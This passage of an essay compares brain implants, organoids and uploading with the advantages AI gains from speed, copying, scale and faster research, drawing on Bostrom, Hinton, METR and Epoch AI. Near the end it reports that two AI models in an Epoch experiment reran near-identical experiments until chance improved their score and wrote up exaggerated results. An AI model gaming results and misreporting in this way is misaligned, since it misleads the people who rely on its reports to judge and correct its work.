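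Some people who build implants accept much of this. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for Paradromics, Angle puts the limit on perception and behaviour at less than 50 bits per second. The company still defends its high-capacity devices in *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*. Jiang argues that an implant may need to record a huge amount of data to recover a few bits reliably, because the activity behind a single intention is noisy and spread over much of the brain. More electrodes can therefore reduce mistakes without making the user think any faster.

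Jiang expects implants to bring large gains at first, by bypassing damaged nerves and predicting what users want, and much smaller gains later. An implant might detect a word that someone has considered and rejected or is only reading silently. The user therefore has to confirm that they meant to say the word before the computer sends it, which takes time. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through an advanced Neuralink might eventually be about as fast as making a phone call.

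The figure of 10 bits per second is contested. As Jiang notes, the estimates come from people using their natural bodies, so they don't rule out that people form plans or ideas faster than their bodies can express them. Neuralink's results are an early test of this, because its users bypass the arm and hand. So far they score about as well as people using a mouse, but this is only weak evidence against faster thought, since the implant samples a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons. If people with much better implants reached hundreds of bits per second on tasks where they chose what to communicate, Zheng and Meister would have to revise their view. Scores that levelled off near the speed of speech would cast serious doubt on Musk's theory.

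Even a much faster output channel might not help with the hardest work. A scientist may spend a month finding an idea that takes one sentence to write down, and sending that sentence instantly would save only a few seconds.

### Adding more brain

A more radical proposal is to add thinking capacity instead of a faster connection. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares electronic implants with brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. He treats a person's capacity as the natural brain's fixed capacity plus whatever the organoids or hardware provide. He sets no upper limit on either addition, assuming sufficiently advanced technology and enough resources.

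Kitamura nevertheless concludes that implants alone will fall behind. He assumes that a decision is a person's own only if the crucial processing happens in their brain. A computer attached to the brain could grow indefinitely, but the brain would still have to handle the information passing between them, so its natural capacity would limit how much the person could decide for themselves. A person with an enormously powerful computer attached could merely be approving its conclusions. His argument is close to Bostrom's point about upgrading the whole brain, though it concerns control more than speed.

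This limit doesn't apply to organoids in Kitamura's model because he counts the added tissue as part of the user's brain. He assumes that larger organoids also pose a greater threat to the user's sense of identity, so he favours combining a smaller amount of tissue with electronics.

The proposal's optimistic result comes largely from its assumptions. Kitamura assumes that AI ability grows exponentially, so the additions to the brain would have to grow exponentially too. If AI matched an ordinary person and then doubled in ability every year, keeping up would take one extra brain's worth of capacity after one year and 1,023 after ten. The added tissue would need blood, space and a way to work with the original brain as a single mind. It would presumably also need to learn, as a child's brain does. Kitamura says that integrating organoids and implants into a human brain remains a challenge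 for future research, and that his model leaves out how fast the technology could develop.

Neuralink has patented something that looks similar. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes neurons that technicians would grow outside the body and lay on the surface of the cortex. The cells would grow into the brain, electrodes or a camera would read their activity, and light would send signals back. This could avoid the damage from today's threads, each of which displaces some brain tissue. But the transplanted neurons would connect the brain to a computer rather than add the thinking capacity Kitamura has in mind.

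## What AI gains from speed, copying and scale

Implants and genetic selection can only improve a brain whose basic design is fixed, while AI developers can change the whole design. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists ten advantages this could give digital minds, five in hardware and five in software. AI Impacts reprints the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. It is Bostrom's main support for his claim that the upper limit of machine intelligence is much higher than that of brains.

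### Faster parts and bigger machines

Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. A 2-gigahertz processor runs two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Brains compensate by using billions of neurons at once, but Bostrom notes that this doesn't help with tasks where each step depends on the one before. Anything a person does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence.

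Signals also travel faster in machines. Nerve fibres carry impulses at 120 metres per second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. Signal speed limits the size of a mind, because parts that are too far apart take too long to communicate. Bostrom calculates how big a system could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. The signal has 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the system's greatest width d is the signal's speed times 0.005 seconds, and a sphere of that width has a volume of πd³/6.

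| Signal | Speed (m/s) | Greatest width | Volume (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve impulse | 120 | 0.6 m | 0.11 |
| Light at 70% of full speed, roughly as in glass fibre | 210 million | 1,050 km | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Light in a vacuum | 300 million | 1,500 km | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

Bostrom's figure for the machine's size matches the middle row. The machine would be about the size of a dwarf planet, eighteen orders of magnitude larger than the biggest brain that could meet the same limit.

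The skull and the body's energy supply, though, limit the size of human brains more tightly than slow nerves do, as Bostrom says. A human brain fills about 1.3 litres, far below the 113-litre limit in the first row. In a data centre one kilometre across, a signal could make the round trip in about a hundredth of a millisecond. That is fast enough for thousands of chips to work closely together on one problem, so nobody needs a computer 1,000 kilometres wide.

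Machines can also have a larger working memory than humans, who can hold only four or five items at once. One estimate that Bostrom cites puts an adult's long-term memory at about a billion bits, less than a cheap phone stores. Unlike brains, chips don't tire after a few hours or start to decay after a few decades, and engineers can attach millions of sensors to them.

### Copying, sharing and editing

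In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) writes that raising a child is slow, while the owner of a digital mind could copy it very quickly for no more than the cost of the hardware to run the copy. Each copy would start with everything the original knew. Bostrom adds that a "copy clan" of near-identical programs with one goal would avoid the conflicts of interest that slow down human organisations. Sotala is more cautious about copies of uploaded people, who might cooperate no better than people do now.

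Copies could also pool what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the past hour. Geoffrey Hinton (2023), a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* that thousands of identical copies of a network can study different data and then average the changes to their weights. These weights are the numbers that set the strength of a network's connections, and they store what it has learned. People have to teach one another, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

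In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of an AI model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they share what they have learned. A person speaking at the natural rate of 39 bits per second would need about 800 years to say that much.

This comparison overstates the machines' advantage. Most of those bits are tiny numerical adjustments, and a single sentence from a teacher can convey an idea that a network might need thousands of examples to learn. Developers also do this averaging mainly while training a model. Once they release it, the copies that talk to users normally keep the same weights, so what one copy works out with a user does not reach the others. Even learning from their own practice is new for these systems. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names three recent models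 as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

The last group of advantages comes from editing. A programmer could test the effect of adding neurons to one region of an emulated brain, which would be hard to do in a living person. Bostrom also suggests giving machines specialised parts for engineering or programming. People see effortlessly because a large part of the brain is devoted to vision, but they have no comparable part for programming and must rely on slow general reasoning.

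Better methods can matter more than better chips. Sotala cites a production-planning problem on which computers' performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and improved algorithms roughly 43,000. Bostrom had already written in *Superintelligence*, a short 2009 essay with the same title as his later book, that advantages of this kind might matter more than processing power and memory.

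Editing only helps if developers can tell which changes are improvements. Sotala points out that intelligence may be a collection of special tricks with no simple theory behind it, in which case improving a mind could be difficult and slow. Developers could still try many changes on copies and keep the ones that worked.

### Why a faster chip is not a faster mind

Bostrom's factor of ten million compares the speeds of individual components, so it doesn't mean that a machine thinks ten million times faster than a person. Each neuron combines signals from thousands of others, and a chip must do many calculations to imitate one neuron. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces.

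Results from current models show how much the two kinds of speed differ. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems in mathematics, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten. If the systems thought ten million times faster than people, 24 hours would equal 27,000 years of work by a mathematician.

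It did so for $36 in total, or about $5 per solved problem, compared with about $23 for OpenAI's system in the previous round. That is a tiny fraction of a mathematician's wages. ProofCouncil, which uses the same model more intensively, solved two more problems, for a total of nine, but spent $1,888, about fifty times as much. Forecasting systems make a similar trade. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes them as slower and more expensive than ordinary AI because they do more work on each question.

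Adding processors has limits too. Sotala gives a rule called Amdahl's law, which applies when a fraction f of a task can be divided among n processors and the rest must happen in sequence:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95% of a task can be divided among processors, a thousand of them finish it only about 20 times faster than one would. Sotala adds that extra processors can still help tackle a larger problem in the same time.

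Copying a good researcher may also bring diminishing returns. In *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Whatever the cause, such a decline would be a reason to doubt that a million copies would make a million times as many discoveries.

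Copies also need chips and power. In CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton himself counts high energy use as a drawback of digital computers. But companies are buying chips in huge numbers. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Amazon added two million Nvidia processors to an earlier order of one million. The cost of computing will limit the number of copies, but with orders this large, the limit could still be very high.

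### The cyborg horse and the Model T

On the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares use a comparison with cyborg horses to argue about which technology will arrive first. Their argument doesn't require a figure for how much faster machines will think. In 1908, when Ford began selling the Model T, anyone adding machinery to a horse would have had to work with its muscles, blood and bones. Ford's engineers could ignore all of that and use wheels.

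Researchers trying to enhance the brain must work with neurons they barely understand and avoid harming the patient, while AI developers can discard a failed design and try another the next day. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that AI researchers would be the first to exploit progress in brain science, in which case that progress may not put enhanced humans ahead of AI.

An analogy can't prove that a modified biological system always comes second to an artificial one, and vaccines are a counterexample. Doctors were improving people's immune systems in the eighteenth century, and nobody has yet built an artificial immune system. Vaccination works because the body does nearly everything itself and needs only a small prompt. Enhancement might beat AI if an equally simple change made brains vastly more capable, but the drugs, genes and implants available so far don't suggest that such a change exists.

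### How fast AI is improving

The order of arrival also depends on how fast AI improves. The most detailed outside study of this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

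There are reasons to be cautious about this estimate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the finding has some independent support from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three out of four measures by April.

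Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. The extrapolation is naive because a trend that feeds on itself can still stop when it meets an obstacle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no such obstacle, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible ones.

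Forecasting gives a direct comparison with skilled people. The website Metaculus sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots, with a score of zero meaning a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' scores:

| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
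| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals' 20-point lead disappeared so quickly that a child from an embryo implanted when they held it would still have been a baby. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. Sheer numbers didn't help the machines either, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Even so, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to competing with the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that they couldn't.

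AI does much worse at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each to find a new way of training AI. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older ideas, while Fable 5 found nothing useful.

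Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated the results. Newer models that had probably seen the published method did better but still failed to match it. This suggests that the models struggle both to think of research ideas and to carry them out.

The experiment covered only one invention, but it fits METR's finding that AI alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's acceleration therefore comes from people and AI working together. Even if that acceleration isn't real, AI improving at its earlier pace could still overtake people long before any selected embryos grew up.

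### Could people keep up by using AI?

People might keep pace with AI by using it, without surgery or genetic selection, much as horse owners could drive a Model T even though their horses could not compete with it.

People surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI tools had already multiplied the value of their work by a median of between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question, and their speed by a median of 3. These self-reports may well be too high. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started instead from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so output had not risen eightfold, but in every model Kwa tried, researchers were getting more than twice as much done. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

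These studies compare people who have AI with people who don't. Neither compares a person using AI with the same AI working alone, which is the comparison needed to tell whether people can keep pace. Epoch AI's experiment suggests that people still add a good deal in research, if only because someone had to catch the inflated results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models scored 65% on the organisation's own everyday tasks, which also leaves plenty for people to do.

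The advantage of pairing a person with an AI may not last. For some years, a person working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but today's engines gain little from human advice. Amdahl's law gives a reason to expect the same elsewhere. If a person has to do 10% of a project, the team can never finish more than ten times faster than the person would alone, however fast the AI becomes. An AI that could also do that 10% would not have this limit. Companies would then be tempted to remove the human part, even where people wanted to keep it as a check.

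Access to AI is also unequal. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the forecaster Peter Wildeford says that AI companies have stronger models than they release and run them with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users have. So the few thousand people who build AI are the most likely to keep pace by using it.

### Would uploaded people have the same advantages?

A whole brain emulation would run on chips, so it could gain from faster hardware and copy itself. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes building emulations or other brain-based minds before AI reaches human level, and then enlarging them, for example by adding neurons. Its author thinks this would avoid the problem of controlling an alien intelligence, because the most powerful minds would be human.

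Emulations would lack some of the advantages on Bostrom's list. He expects that the first ones could not easily swap memories, since each would store them in a format specific to the brain it came from. They would also be harder to edit than a program designed for editing. And an emulation must reproduce the brain in detail, while AI developers can use any method that works. Sotala cites an estimate that running an emulation in real time would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second, and notes that an AI might need much less.

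The bigger difficulty is that uploading would have to arrive before human-level AI. One reply to the forum post calls this unlikely, which fits Bostrom's prediction that emulation research would help AI engineers first. Research meant to help humans keep pace with AI could therefore help AI overtake them. In The Conversation, Bostrom called the likely result of emulation research "neuromorphic AI" and considered it a bad way to reach AI, because engineers could succeed without fully understanding what they had built.

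That prediction depended on AI developers needing the help. They built today's leading models by training large networks on text and other data, without scanning anyone's brain, and no one has yet emulated a human brain.
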